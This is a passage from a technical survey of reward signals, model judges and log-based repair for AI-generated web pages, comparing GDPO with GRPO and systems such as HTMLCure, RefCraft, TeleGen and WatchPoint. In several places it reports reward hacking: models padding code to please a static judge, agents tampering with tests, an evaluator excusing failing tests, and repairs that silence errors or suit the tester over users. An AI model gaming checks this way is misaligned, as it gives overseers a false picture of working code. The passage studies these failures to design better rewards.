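GRPO adds up an attempt's scores and compares the total with those of the rest of the group. The score that varies most within the group has the most influence on the total, even if it isn't the most important. AesCode instead uses GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization), which Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA introduced in *GDPO* (2026). GDPO applies GRPO's advantage formula to each score separately. AesCode then averages these advantages over the scores that apply to the attempt.

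Suppose four attempts at a sales dashboard throw 0, 0, 1 and 5 exceptions, and are scored only on execution and a visual rubric. The standard deviation is about 0.35 for the execution scores and about 0.07 for the visual scores.

| Attempt | Execution | Visual | Sum | GRPO advantage | Execution advantage | Visual advantage | GDPO average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no errors | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 | +0.59 | +0.84 | −1.41 | −0.28 |
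| 2, no errors | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.60 | +0.89 | +0.84 | 0.00 | +0.42 |
| 3, one error | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1.37 | +0.20 | −0.09 | +1.41 | +0.66 |
| 4, five errors | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.74 | −1.68 | −1.60 | 0.00 | −0.80 |

GRPO ranks attempt 2 first and attempt 3 third. GDPO ranks attempt 3 first, although it threw an exception, and makes the error-free attempt 1 less likely. The execution scores vary about five times as much as the visual scores, so they dominate the sum that GRPO normalizes. GDPO normalizes each score separately, so a lead of 0.1 in the visual score outweighs a single exception.

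GDPO can also penalize an error more heavily than GRPO does. Suppose the visual scores are 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and only the attempt that scored 0.9 throws an exception. GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of +0.36, because its high visual score easily outweighs the error, while GDPO gives it −0.20. This second group is probably closer to those late in training, when most attempts run without errors.

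In that group, the last attempt's execution advantage is −1.73 whether it throws one exception or five, because the other three attempts are tied. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) states the general rule that multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change its normalized values. The exponential curve therefore matters only when a group contains at least three different error counts, as the first group does. If the harness had subtracted the same amount for each error in the first group, attempt 3, which threw one exception, would have an execution advantage of +0.24 because another attempt threw five. With the exponential curve, its advantage is −0.09.

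Dividing by the spread can also give a minor reward far too much influence. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes agents that earned a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. When this reward caused most of the variation within a group, the division canceled its coefficient. Training collapsed at every coefficient tested over a tenfold range. Those runs used GRPO. GDPO divides every score by its own spread, so anyone who wants an error to count for less has to apply the weight after the division. AesCode weights all applicable scores equally. If one of eight attempts throws an exception, its execution advantage is −2.65, which lowers its average over seven scores by 0.38.

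There is good evidence that GDPO works better than GRPO, but not all results agree. Liu and colleagues compared the two on tool use, mathematics and programming, and GDPO generally did better. On tool use, they also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, and the model never learned the required output format. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports a separate test in which accuracy stayed at its peak when the rewards were normalized separately, but drifted down when they were added before normalization. However, *What Broke & Why* (2026) lists four GDPO variants that all failed to beat a single combined reward. One crashed or was unstable and another ran out of memory, so not every failure counts against the method. The paper attributes the simplest variant's failure to four secondary rewards diluting the one for correct answers.

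### Whether the error penalty helps

Gao and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter model with parts of the training changed. Their rule score is the average of the text, boundary, and table-and-chart scores. The visual score comes from a separate checklist with about 36 questions per page.

| Training | Rule score | Visual score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's examples only | 79.28 | 65.86 |
| Plus execution, text, boundary, and table and chart rewards | 90.47 | 66.59 |
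| Plus all seven rewards, added together (GRPO) | 90.32 | 70.68 |
| Plus all seven rewards, normalized separately (GDPO) | 90.07 | 75.80 |

Replacing GDPO with GRPO lowered the visual score by 5.12 points and left the rule score almost unchanged. The change applied to all seven rewards at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the execution score.

No experiment removes the execution score or changes the 0.4 in its formula. The second row comes closest, but there the execution reward is used alongside three others, and the rule score measures exactly those three. The researchers use the execution score only for diagnosis and don't include it in any reported result.

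The penalty probably had little effect during reinforcement learning. The execution score was already close to its maximum after the models had learned from GPT-5.5's examples, so most groups of attempts probably contained no errors to compare. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of throwing an exception, about 8% of groups of eight would contain one, or about 10 of the 128 requests in each training step.

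The log may have helped more earlier, when the researchers were choosing examples. GPT-5.5 wrote three pages for each example, and the researchers scored them with their reward system and kept the best one if it scored above 0.85. Pages with uncaught errors were therefore less likely to be chosen, but they still could be, because one error lowers an equally weighted average of seven scores by only about 0.05.

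The closest thing to an isolated test of an error reward comes from programming problems. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with rewards for passing tests and for keeping answers short. They then repeated the training with a third reward, which was 1 if the program compiled and ran without errors and 0 otherwise. The table shows the GDPO results without and with this reward.

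| Problem set | Programs with errors | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Apps | 23.5% → 18.8% | 68.3% → 67.8% |
| CodeContests | 13.2% → 2.5% | 65.8% → 65.6% |
| Codeforces | 5.6% → 1.8% | 71.2% → 69.4% |
| Taco | 36.2% → 28.0% | 48.4% → 45.1% |

The model made far fewer errors on every set, but its programs didn't become more correct. With GRPO, the share of tests passed rose slightly on three sets and fell on Taco. Rewarding a model for code that runs without errors seems to teach it only to avoid errors.

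The result may not apply to web pages. A program that crashes usually fails its tests anyway, so the third reward mostly repeated information the model already had. AesCode has no tests of what a page does, so its execution score overlaps less with the other rewards.

Liu and colleagues also found that a model tends to maximize its easiest reward first, and that lowering that reward's weight often changes little. In their mathematics experiments, the easy reward was for short answers. When they gave it only to answers that were also correct, accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO, although more answers ran over the length limit. A web harness could similarly give credit for a clean log only to pages that pass a check of their main function.

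### Pages with almost nothing to click

AesCode's pages are mostly static, and their scripts mainly draw charts. Of the 300 requests in its benchmark, 211 require neither a chart nor a table, so a correct page often needs no JavaScript. One request is for a mockup of a data investigation tool with the labels "Search" and "Add to scope". Buttons with no code behind them, like those in version F, would satisfy that request. Clicking rarely causes errors on such pages, so a harness that never clicks misses few errors.

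A page can still replace a working part with a picture of it. Gao and colleagues trained three versions of the 8-billion-parameter model to reproduce the reference picture, one by imitation and two with an added reward for visual similarity or quality. The untrained model used a real ECharts chart in 73 of the 89 benchmark requests that involve a chart or table. The three trained versions did so in only 15, 8 and 26, and mostly drew static shapes instead. The log doesn't show this failure either, because a drawing made of HTML and CSS can't throw an exception. The drawing would even get a slightly higher execution score, since real charts sometimes fail. AesCode avoids the problem with its table and chart score, which reads the data from the live chart. Its 8-billion-parameter model used real charts in 80 of the 89 requests.

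Interactive pages need more than this. *CogEvol* (2026) describes training models to write interactive learning pages, including games, using a reward based only on static images of each page. The games looked good in the opening screenshot but didn't work. The developers then added a probe that tries the controls and a gate for serious failures, and trained again from the same starting point with the same data. Training with the old reward had lowered game scores by 12.1 points, while training with the new one raised them by 5.8. The benchmark uses the same probe as the reward, so part of the gain may come from learning to satisfy the probe. A larger model trained with the old reward dropped 9.7 points on games when scored by the screenshot judge, and 36 when scored by the judge with the probe.

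## Giving the logs to a model judge: Qwen's front-end judges, HTMLCure and RefCraft

AesCode's formula deducts the same amount from a page's score for any single uncaught exception, whether it disables the whole calendar or only a decorative animation. Someone who read the error message and the code could tell these cases apart. Several systems from 2026 give the log to a language model, which could in principle do the same.

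### Console errors next to the code

*The Verification Horizon* (June 2026) describes the Qwen Team's two judges for web pages. The static judge scores a page without trying its features. It gets the user's request, the full source code, and screenshots of the first window and the whole page, sometimes with another taken after the harness has opened tabs and other hidden content. It also gets a list of any console errors the browser logged.

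The judge scores each checklist item from 0 to 10. About 38% of the items concern what the page does, 19% its content, and the rest its appearance, layout, ease of use and technical quality. The Qwen Team instructs the judge that features relying on failing code probably don't work and should be scored accordingly. A feature that exists but is broken should get between 2 and 5. If the code and the screenshots disagree, the judge should look for the reason, such as a JavaScript error or a file that failed to load.

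These instructions suit version E of the booking page. A judge reading the code could detect that the logged error comes before the lines for the menu and calendar, where it does far more harm than at the end of the script. It could also detect that nothing in version C uses the missing `analytics.js`. A fixed formula based on the number of errors can't make either distinction.

The code can also reveal faults that don't appear in the log. Version F has no scripts, so a careful reader would know that its buttons don't work. Versions B and D are harder, because the judge has to notice one missing `Number(...)`. A stricter version of the instructions tells the judge that a feature can be broken even when there are no errors, and to look for missing click handlers and wrong element names.

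### Ranking models and ranking pages

The Qwen Team compared the static judge with human evaluations on 671 tasks and eight models, using two language models as the judge.

| Judge model | Instructions | Rank correlation with people | Agreement on single comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Default | 0.810 | 40.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Strict | 0.810 | 41.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | Default | 0.905 | 34.2% |
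| Qwen3.6-Max | Strict | 0.905 | 36.1% |

The rank correlation is 1 if the judge and the people put the eight models in the same order, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. A second correlation in the paper, Kendall's τ, implies that Qwen3.7-Plus ordered 24 of the 28 possible pairs of models as people did, and Qwen3.6-Max ordered 25. The difference between 0.810 and 0.905 therefore reflects a difference of only one in the number of pairs ordered as people did.

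The last column covers 15,698 comparisons, presumably between two models' pages for the same task. If every comparison had a winner, random guessing would match people's choices half the time, so agreement of 34% to 41% suggests that ties count as a third result. The strict instructions spread the scores out more, which would produce fewer ties. Agreement did rise slightly, but the judge still disagreed with people on most comparisons.

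A judge can be this unreliable about pages and still rank models well, because random mistakes cancel out over many tasks. Suppose model X is better than model Y, but the judge prefers X's page only 55% of the time. Over 671 independent tasks, X would win most of them with more than 99% probability.

GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, compares several attempts by the same model at the same request. These are probably more alike than pages by different models, and so harder to rank. Random mistakes by the judge slow training but tend to average out over many steps. A consistent mistake, such as always overlooking a logged error on an attractive page, makes training keep favoring attractive pages with errors. A judge can have a high rank correlation across eight models and still make this mistake.

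### Longer code and higher scores

When the Qwen Team used static judges as the reward, the models learned to write more and more CSS and JavaScript because longer code scored higher. The team calls this length exploitation and treats it as reward hacking. The team saw a similar problem in ordinary programming tasks, where some agents tampered with the tests.

A judge that reads code may give credit for a handler that looks right but never runs. Console logs do little to prevent this, because unused code and extra CSS don't throw exceptions.

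The interactive judge got better results. Models trained with it scored higher on test tasks than those trained with static judges, and the length of their pages stayed stable. It works in four steps:

1. The harness loads the page and collects its current state, the keys it responds to, and its accessibility tree, which is the browser's description of the page for tools such as screen readers. A model also writes a list of critical and detailed requirements.
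2. A planner writes the whole list of clicks, keystrokes and other actions in one pass.
3. Playwright carries out the actions and records the interaction trace of screenshots, DOM changes and console output.
4. The judge scores the page from this trace, frames from the screen recordings and the source code.

Planning everything at once takes less compute than having an agent decide what to do after each click, and it prevents one bad decision from leading to another. But the plan can't respond to what a click reveals. If the "Book" button opened a form asking for the guest's name, the plan might have no step for filling it in.

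The judge could catch B, D and F from the trace alone, because their confirmations stay empty after the click. Only B's trace includes an exception, so for D and F the judge would have to find the cause in the source code. Version C shows the correct confirmation, which is good evidence that the missing visitor counter did no harm.

The Qwen Team attributes the stable length to a reward based on what the page does rather than on its code. That can't be the whole explanation, because the interactive judge reads the code too. Perhaps the trace lets the judge check the code against the result, so a long handler adds little to the reward if clicking the button changes nothing.

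### How much the interactive judge helped

The Qwen Team also used the interactive judge to choose training examples. An unfinished version of Qwen3.7-Plus wrote four pages for each request, the judge picked the best one, and the team trained the model on the chosen pages. The model's score in the team's human evaluation rose from 78 to 84, and its rating on the automated benchmark QwenWebBench rose from 1509 to 1545. With ratings of this kind, a 36-point lead normally means about a 55% chance of winning a comparison.

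Both benchmarks are internal. The paper gives no result for the same training on pages picked at random or by the static judge, so some of the improvement may come from the additional training. The human evaluation is better evidence than the rating because the team also uses the interactive judge to score QwenWebBench.

The paper promises detailed ablations of the judge (experiments that remove or change one part at a time), but its Appendix E mostly measures how much the ratings vary when the team repeats a step. When the judge scored the same recordings five times, the standard deviation was 8.5 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 11.4 for an unfinished version of Qwen3.7-Max. The 36-point gain is larger than the widest spread in any set of five repeated runs, which was 30.4 points.

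None of these experiments removes the console output, so they don't show whether the error messages improved the scoring compared with using only the screenshots and DOM changes.

One experiment in the appendix does change how the harness tests a page, by giving the planner the checklist before it chooses its actions. Both models' ratings rose by about 15 points although their pages hadn't changed, most likely because the original plans had missed some working features. That rise is nearly half the difference that the extra training made for Qwen3.7-Plus.

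### HTMLCure: one model observes and another scores

*HTMLCure* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the judging between two model calls. The first, the Analyst, gets screenshots in the order the harness took them, facts about the code, serious console errors, exceptions and the results of trying the controls. It describes the page and marks each requirement as done, broken or missing, with evidence, but gives no scores.

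The second call, the Scorer, gets the Analyst's report and the browser's measurements, but no screenshots. An attractive page can therefore influence the Scorer only through the Analyst's description.

The Scorer's instructions include the number of console errors and exceptions, but the messages go to the Analyst. If the Analyst doesn't explain that version C's 404 is harmless, the Scorer has only a count, much as the fixed formulas do. The Analyst can also misread the screenshots, because its instructions treat identical frames after an interaction as proof that the interaction is broken. That would be wrong for a button that plays a sound or copies text to the clipboard.

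The Scorer is also instructed to deduct more for a broken feature than for a missing one. A person might well prefer a missing button to one that fails. But in training, this rule could teach a model to leave out a difficult feature, such as a calendar, rather than risk getting it wrong.

In the published benchmark, HTMLBench, the model's opinion has a much smaller role. An interactive page can earn 100 points:

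| Part of the score | Points | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rendering | 10 | Browser checks |
| Visual design | 20 | Model judge |
| Functionality | 55 | Scripted tests |
| Interactivity | 10 | Browser probes |
| Code quality | 5 | Static checks |

The benchmark has 400 requests and 6,000 scripted tests. Claude Opus 4.7's pages averaged 9.2 of the 10 points for rendering but passed only 39.8% of the tests, so here too, pages that render well often fail when used.

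The interactivity score is less convincing and hardly separates the models. Every model in the main comparison averaged between 0.9 and 1.4 points, out of a possible average of about 8.5 once requests without interaction are left out. Either almost no page responds properly or the probes are too strict.

### When an error should lead to a repair

HTMLCure also uses the browser evidence to repair pages. Kimi-K2.5 wrote one page for each of about 97,000 requests, and only about 15% of the pages were good enough to use without repair. Fixed rules then determined the type of repair. A console error or a failed probe can lead to a bug fix, but the repairs the rules allow depend on the page's total score.

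The best repair depends on how good the page already is. Wu and colleagues analyzed 592,830 repair attempts. A complete rewrite added 14.2 points on average to pages that scored below 40, and fixing a broken interaction added 11.3 to pages between 40 and 79. For pages at 80 or above, rewriting lowered the score by 2.7 points on average, and 17% of rewrites lowered it by at least 10. If the harmless 404 in version C led to a rewrite, the rewrite could easily do more damage than the error.

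The researchers used the repaired pages to train other models. In one experiment, they trained a 27-billion-parameter model on 12,392 examples from each of three sources:

| Training pages | HTMLBench score | Scripted tests passed | MiniAppBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All valid pages | 45.0 | 41.2% | 62.5 |
| Only pages that already scored 80 or more | 48.2 | 41.0% | 71.8 |
| Pages accepted after repair | 49.9 | 43.7% | 75.1 |

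MiniAppBench, a separate benchmark, wasn't used to choose the repairs, so the improvement there can't come just from learning HTMLCure's scoring. Choosing pages with high scores didn't raise the share of HTMLBench tests passed, but using repaired pages raised it by 2.5 percentage points. However, the experiment tests the whole process, and Wu and colleagues don't report results for a version without console errors.

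### RefCraft: a judge that never sees the code

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) leave more of the decisions to measurement in *RefCraft*. In each of their 300 tasks, a coding agent has to build a page using screenshots of one to five existing pages, for example borrowing the colors of one and the layout of another. They break each task into separate requirements and decide in advance whether a program or a vision-language model will check each one.

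The program checks requirements that a browser can measure, such as the contrast between two colors or whether a control changes the page's state, and returns a pass or a fail. The model scores each matter of style or meaning from 0 to 3. It gets the relevant screenshots and measurements but not the HTML. Wang and colleagues use a program wherever a reliable check is possible, because vision models can be too lenient.

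A model can't raise its score just by writing long code, since this judge never reads the code. But the judge also can't tell B, D and F apart. They deserve the same score for the dead "Book" button, but anyone repairing them would need the log or the code.

The final score for a task is the lowest of three numbers: the average over all requirements, the score for following the reference pages, and a score for core functions. The core score is that of the essential function that works least well. If taking a booking were essential, a beautiful hotel page whose "Book" button did nothing would get zero. This rule is as severe as a gate, but it depends on whether the page works, not whether it logs an error, so C would lose nothing for its missing file.

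The rule strongly affects the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 61.45 over the requirements and 65.00 for following the references, but only 33.44 for core functions. Its overall score was 19.01, the lowest of nine models. This is below all three averages because the minimum applies to each task separately. GPT-6 Astra came first with 52.12, largely because its core functions scored 94.89.

Ten web developers independently evaluated 100 of the pages. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two columns use slightly different statistics, so small gaps between them mean little.

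| Type of requirement | Developers with each other | RefCraft with developers |
|---|---|---|
| Specific visual features | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Overall style | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Interactive behavior | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| All requirements | 0.72 | 0.64 |

RefCraft came close to the developers on features such as color but did less well on interaction, even though its harness clicks and measures. Some interactions take several steps to check. For example, Grok 4.6 built a music sequencer that followed the reference pages, but its save function didn't keep the user's edits. A harness would have to make an edit, save it and look at it again to detect this. The log might well be empty, because losing data doesn't necessarily cause an exception.

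### Counting the same fault twice

A judge with several kinds of evidence can deduct points for the same fault more than once. If the "Book" button in version B doesn't work, the page might fail separate checklist items for the button, the confirmation message and the absence of JavaScript errors. On a list of 26 equally weighted items, failing all three would lower the score by 11.5 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for failing one. The larger deduction may be justified because booking is the purpose of the page, but not because the failure shows up in three places.

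Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cookie-Bench*, try to avoid this by giving only two scores, functionality and aesthetics, defined so that each failure falls under just one. A button that gives the wrong result affects functionality, while a jerky transition affects aesthetics. For each score, the judge weighs how serious the faults are and gives a single number. They argue that a checklist with equal weights would lose information about severity.

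A vision-language model first gets a screenshot, the runtime errors and an inventory of the page's elements, and gives provisional scores. An agent then explores the page while the harness records video and sound. The judge sets the final scores after seeing all the evidence, and can overturn the provisional ones. In an example based on Super Mario, the first stage found all the requested mechanics and gave a high score, but the video showed that the character couldn't jump far enough to cross a gap. The jump's length is just a number in the code, so a wrong value wouldn't normally cause an error.

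Yang and colleagues delay the final decision because an early judgment can bias how a judge interprets later evidence. The provisional scores could still have that effect, since the judge starts from them. An alarming but harmless error at load might lower the first score and bias the judge against a page that works.

### Ignoring the log or relying on it too much

A model judge can also dismiss good evidence of a fault. The Qwen Team found this in a different experiment, in which an AI agent evaluated complete software projects. The agent sometimes excused failing tests by arguing that the program's behavior was acceptable, and sometimes fixed bugs before grading the code. A web judge could similarly excuse a console error, especially if the screenshot looked good.

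As the evaluator's instructions grew more detailed over four versions, the share of tasks on which it picked the best project rose from 57.9% to 67.4%. A fifth version added more rules and prohibited commands, and the share fell to 59.6%. Telling a web judge how to treat every possible console message might therefore make it less accurate.

The opposite mistake is to assume that any error breaks the page. The Qwen Team's instruction about failing code is sensible, but the judge has to work out which features depend on that code. A harness can help by recording which action came just before each error and whether the expected result appeared. If clicking "Book" produces the correct confirmation, the judge has little reason to deduct for a missing visitor counter. But when the click causes an exception and the confirmation stays empty, the judge can use the log to explain the failure.

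Developers could test their judge by scoring the same pages with and without the log. Adding the log should lower version E's score and leave version C's almost unchanged. If both scores fall, the judge is penalizing the presence of an error rather than its effect. If neither changes, the judge isn't using the log or had already detected E's fault in the code.

The best case for letting a model read the log is the hotel page that sends a booking to a missing address and then confirms it. AesCode's formula would ignore the 404, and WebGen-R1's harness would never click the button. A judge with the network log and the source code could connect the failed request to the booking, see that the code never checks the response, and conclude that the hotel has no record of the guest.

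## TeleGen and other systems that use logs to repair pages

Repairing a broken page tests the usefulness of a log more directly than judging the page does. A model can repair the same page twice, once with the log and once without, and the test harness can run the same tests on both results. If the log adds no useful information beyond the failed tests, the two repairs should do equally well.

In October 2026, Luo and colleagues reported tests of a system called TeleGen on 101 generated sites. Sites repaired with logs passed 76.2% of the tests, and sites repaired without them passed 67.7%. But TeleGen's logs contain much more than a browser records by itself, because a model first adds logging code to each site.

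### How TeleGen works

TeleGen takes each site through seven steps:

1. A model writes the site from a request in *WebGen-Bench*, the benchmark that WebGen-R1's developers also used.
2. WebVoyager, a browser agent, tries the benchmark's test tasks and decides which ones succeed.
3. The model adds logging code to a copy of the site.
4. WebVoyager repeats the tasks on the copy while the new code prints what happens.
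5. The model compresses the logs into a short brief.
6. The model repairs the original site, which has no logging code, with the help of the brief.
7. WebVoyager tries the tasks again on the repaired site.

In step 3, the model gets the list of tasks and one source file at a time. It can make up to eight small edits per file, which print a line when the user clicks something, the page sends a request, some data changes or the code handles an error. Its instructions forbid it to fix bugs. In version D of the booking page, whose empty `catch` block hides the error, the edited click handler might look like this:

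```js
book.addEventListener("click", () => {
  console.log("[Telemetry] Interaction: Book clicked");
  try {
    const date = document.getElementById("date").textContent;
    const price = book.dataset.price;
    document.getElementById("message").textContent =
      "Booked for " + date + " May, €" + price.toFixed(2);
  } catch (error) {
    console.log("[Telemetry] Error: " + error.message);
  }
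});
```

The log would now include "price.toFixed is not a function", which the browser never reports for the unedited version. If WebVoyager pressed "Book" and the first line didn't appear, its absence would show that the click never reached the handler.

The logs average 52.9 kilobytes per site, while the brief averages only 477 bytes, or roughly 80 words. The brief should describe events in order and point out gaps, such as a request that succeeded without changing the page, but it must not recommend a fix.

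### How much the logs helped

Luo and colleagues compared three ways of repairing the same sites, with one attempt each. In all three, the model had the source code, the tasks, the expected results and the list of passes and failures. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did all the programming.

| Version of the sites | Tasks passed, of 647 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 399 | 61.7% |
| Repaired without logs | 438 | 67.7% |
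| Repaired with raw logs | 484 | 74.8% |
| Repaired with the brief | 493 | 76.2% |

Sites repaired with the brief passed 106 tasks that they failed when repaired without logs, and failed 51 that they passed when repaired without logs. Tasks on the same site often pass or fail together, so it helps to compare whole sites too. The brief led to a better result on 48 sites, a worse one on 16 and the same one on 37. If the logs were useless, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand experiments.

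Raw logs accounted for most of the benefit, adding 46 passed tasks. Compressing them added only 9 more, which could well be chance. Compression also reduced total tokens by just 1.6%, presumably because a model still has to read the raw logs to compress them.

Repair cost $0.28 per site without logs and $0.41 with the brief, so each additional passed task cost less than 25 cents. The time per site hardly changed. The researchers didn't test whether spending the same money on more repair attempts without logs would have helped as much.

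*WebGen-Agent* (Lu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) lets a model revise a site up to 20 times, using installation and start-up errors, comments on a screenshot and a browser agent's test results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 51.9% on the same benchmark with this system, compared with 26.4% in another coding agent, Bolt.diy. The two agents differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback.

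TeleGen's logs improved repair with every model tested, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained the most. The gain over repair without logs was 5.7 percentage points for Qwen3.5-Plus, 5.1 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 2.9 for Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

Luo and colleagues also used *Web-Bench*, which has 50 projects, each with 20 programming tasks that build on one another. A model that fails a task gets a second attempt with the error messages from the tests. Second attempts raised the share of completed tasks from 14.2% to 21.7%, or to 29.8% when the model also got TeleGen's evidence. Playwright scripts check the results, so this gain can't come from making pages easier for a browser agent to use.

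The gain is 81 more completed tasks, but it may reflect far fewer successful repairs. *WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026) reports that the benchmark skips the rest of a project once a model has failed a task twice, so one early repair can make many later successes possible. With Qwen3.5-Plus, TeleGen's evidence raised the share only from 21.9% to 24.2%.

### Repairs that help the user and repairs that help the tester

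The 106 *WebGen-Bench* tasks that passed only with the brief fall into these groups:

| Type of failure | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Moving between pages | 33 |
| Forms and other input | 30 |
| Design | 23 |
| Logging in | 11 |
| Other, including search and export | 9 |

A log of a click and what followed can show why the right page didn't appear. The link may have no handler, the address may be wrong, or the site may have sent the user back to the login page. These problems need different fixes, but they all produce the same test result.

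However, some of the 106 tasks would probably have passed after another repair attempt without logs, because results can vary considerably from one repair to the next. The raw logs and the brief come from the same test runs, yet the sites repaired with them differed on 121 tasks. Chance might explain part of the design group, although Luo and colleagues argue that many of those failures involved elements that appear only after a click or a filter.

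To check the tester, WebVoyager, one person reviewed 60 of its verdicts on the repaired sites and agreed with 54. In a second check, which covered 30 of the 106 tasks, 24 sites had a functional repair and 2 had both a repair and clearer feedback. The other 4 had already worked, and the change only made them easier for the agent to use or assess.

If the same proportion holds for all 106, about 14 of the gains made no functional difference. Subtracting them would reduce the net gain from 55 tasks to 41, or from 8.5 percentage points to 6.3, assuming all 51 losses were real.

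In the paper's main case study, WebVoyager had to choose a client from an ordinary dropdown list on a site for recording sales calls. The log showed that the list had loaded but no selection followed. The repair model replaced the dropdown with a set of clickable cards, and the task then passed.

The log contains no evidence that a person would have had trouble with the dropdown. WebVoyager can click, type and scroll, but its instructions include no command for choosing an option from a list. The better fix was to give the tester such a command, which Playwright already has. For a company with 300 clients, the repair may have made the site worse, since 300 cards take up much more room than one dropdown. Custom cards can also be harder to use with a keyboard or screen reader unless the programmer adds the support that the browser's own dropdown has built in.

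The model also gets the test tasks when it first writes the site, when it adds the logging code and when it makes the repair, and WebVoyager uses the same tasks for the final score. The 76.2% is therefore not comparable with scores for models that worked only from the request, such as WebGen-R1's 29.21%. The comparison between repairs is fairer, since the model had the tasks for all of them. But it doesn't show whether a repaired site works better in ways the tasks don't cover. Holding back some tasks for the final score would test that.

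The two versions of the repair instructions with logs also rank what to fix first, with missing features at the top, while the version without logs has no ranking. This difference is probably too small to explain all 8.5 points, but it could explain some of them.

### Would the browser's own log be enough?

TeleGen's logs combine the lines that the model adds with exceptions and failed requests. Luo and colleagues didn't test repairs using only the messages a browser produces on its own, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit an ordinary console log would provide.

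It may well be a small part. In the dropdown case, there was no browser error, and the useful evidence was that clients had loaded but no selection had followed. Many other bugs also give wrong output without an error message, as when a handler updates the wrong element.

The missing comparison would be easy to run because TeleGen asks the model to mark each added line with the word "Telemetry". A program could remove those lines and give the repair model the rest. If most of the gain disappeared, harness developers would know to add logging code and not just listen for errors.

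*SimStep* (Kaputa, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) helps teachers create interactive science simulations, for example of a hot-air balloon, and uses the browser's own errors to repair them. After Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a simulation, a program clicks every button in a headless browser, collects all the JavaScript errors and sends them back to the model to fix. The model then writes test cases, which another program runs with extra logging and screenshots.

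This would expose the faults in versions B and E of the booking page but not those in D and F. A simulation also depends on sliders, so an error that occurs only at a certain balloon temperature could go undetected until the later tests.

The researchers say the later tests very reliably lead to fixes for logical errors, but they give no success rate. Some of the 11 teachers in their study felt lost when correcting a simulation. The researchers added the automated testing in response, so the study couldn't measure its effect. The other evaluation scored the diagrams that SimStep makes before it writes code.

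### When the evidence misleads the repair model

Evidence from a browser can also make a repair worse. WatchPoint inspects a *Web-Bench* project after a failed first attempt. It uses one model call to write a Playwright script that opens the page, clicks elements and reads their properties, and another to write a script that checks the files and the server. Both scripts print short facts, such as a layout property set to `wrap` when the test requires `wrap-reverse`, and the programming model gets these facts without interpretation.

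An earlier version had another model, GLM-5, interpret the observations first. In a calculator project, the programming model had added two memory buttons with only a small display error. GLM-5 falsely reported that the wrong page had loaded, that one of the buttons was missing and that the server had suffered a critical failure, so the programming model abandoned its code and spent more than 40 steps looking for server problems. Across the project's 20 tasks, first-attempt successes fell from 11 to 4.

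Yang and colleagues say that GLM-5 invented the errors, including the page title "Blog". Their log excerpt suggests that the script partly caused the problem. It had connected to an outdated port, and the observations it passed to GLM-5 already included the title "Blog", a count of zero buttons and a 504 error. GLM-5 then treated the 504, a temporary warning from the development server, as proof that the server had failed.

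The drop from 11 to 4 may also be partly due to chance. WatchPoint runs only after a first attempt has failed, so it can reduce later first-attempt successes only indirectly. For example, it could lead the model to damage code that later tasks need. Elsewhere, the researchers treat differences in first attempts as random variation. One project's first-attempt score fell from 30% to 0% between two runs of the same model.

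Passing on raw facts doesn't help if they come from the wrong place. In a drawing project, the newer version's scripts also used the wrong ports, and the browser logged a failed request with status 426. The programming model had just written a correct CSS rule, but it acted on the error, used all 30 of its steps on the build settings and failed, so the benchmark skipped all 20 tasks. The error was a false alarm from a different server, and even a careful reading of the message would not have linked it to the page. A harness can guard against such mistakes by storing the page's address with every message and checking that the address belongs to the project under test.

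WatchPoint's benefits are less certain than TeleGen's. A weaker programming model, MiniMax M2.7, fixed 38 of 66 failed tasks (57.6%) with WatchPoint's observations, and 45.1% in a separate run with only the test errors. With so few tasks, the 12.5-point difference could easily be chance. Over the whole benchmark, the share of completed tasks rose from 26.6% to 28.1%, well within the roughly 6-point variation Yang and colleagues measured between runs.

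Much of the evidence also came from outside the browser. The browser script returned an observation for 36 of the 66 tasks, while the script that checked files and servers returned one for 59. For projects built with interface libraries such as React and Vue, the browser script succeeded on 1 of 15 tasks.

WatchPoint reads a project's list of packages and runs its scripts only for plain web pages, interface libraries and libraries that manage a page's data. It skips database, full-stack, CSS and build-tool projects, though the network log could be especially useful for full-stack projects, whose pages depend on a server.

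Two graduate students replaced WatchPoint on five projects, and the model fixed 12 of the 22 tasks they commented on. One comment was only "I think it's fine", but the next attempt still succeeded. The model still had the test errors, which were evidently enough. Researchers therefore can't learn much about the value of any added evidence from a high repair rate unless they also test repairs of the same failures without it.

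The evidence may help a stronger programming model less. With GLM-5 as the programmer, the share of completed tasks fell from 44.5% to 37.7% when GPT-5.4 supplied the observations. The researchers attribute this to irrelevant or misleading observations, but they acknowledge that the drop overlaps with the variation between runs.

### Having the browser confirm each repair

A repair model can silence an error without fixing the page. If it handled version B's exception with an empty `catch` block, it would produce version D. To detect this, the harness has to press "Book" again and look for the confirmation.

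*WebWorld* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes this a condition for accepting any repair. A vision-language model first examines screenshots, the DOM, the console and the results of trying the controls, and describes a problem. A planner then turns the description into a specific test that lists the actions to perform, the result to expect and the features that must keep working. For version B, the menu and calendar would have to keep working.

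The browser runs the test on the repaired page. If the result is right and every feature confirmed in earlier rounds still works, the system accepts the repair and adds the new feature to the list it checks in later rounds. Otherwise it rejects the repair, but the reason can guide the next attempt. For changes that don't involve interaction, the system can accept a visual change confined to the right area or a low-risk addition to the page's content.

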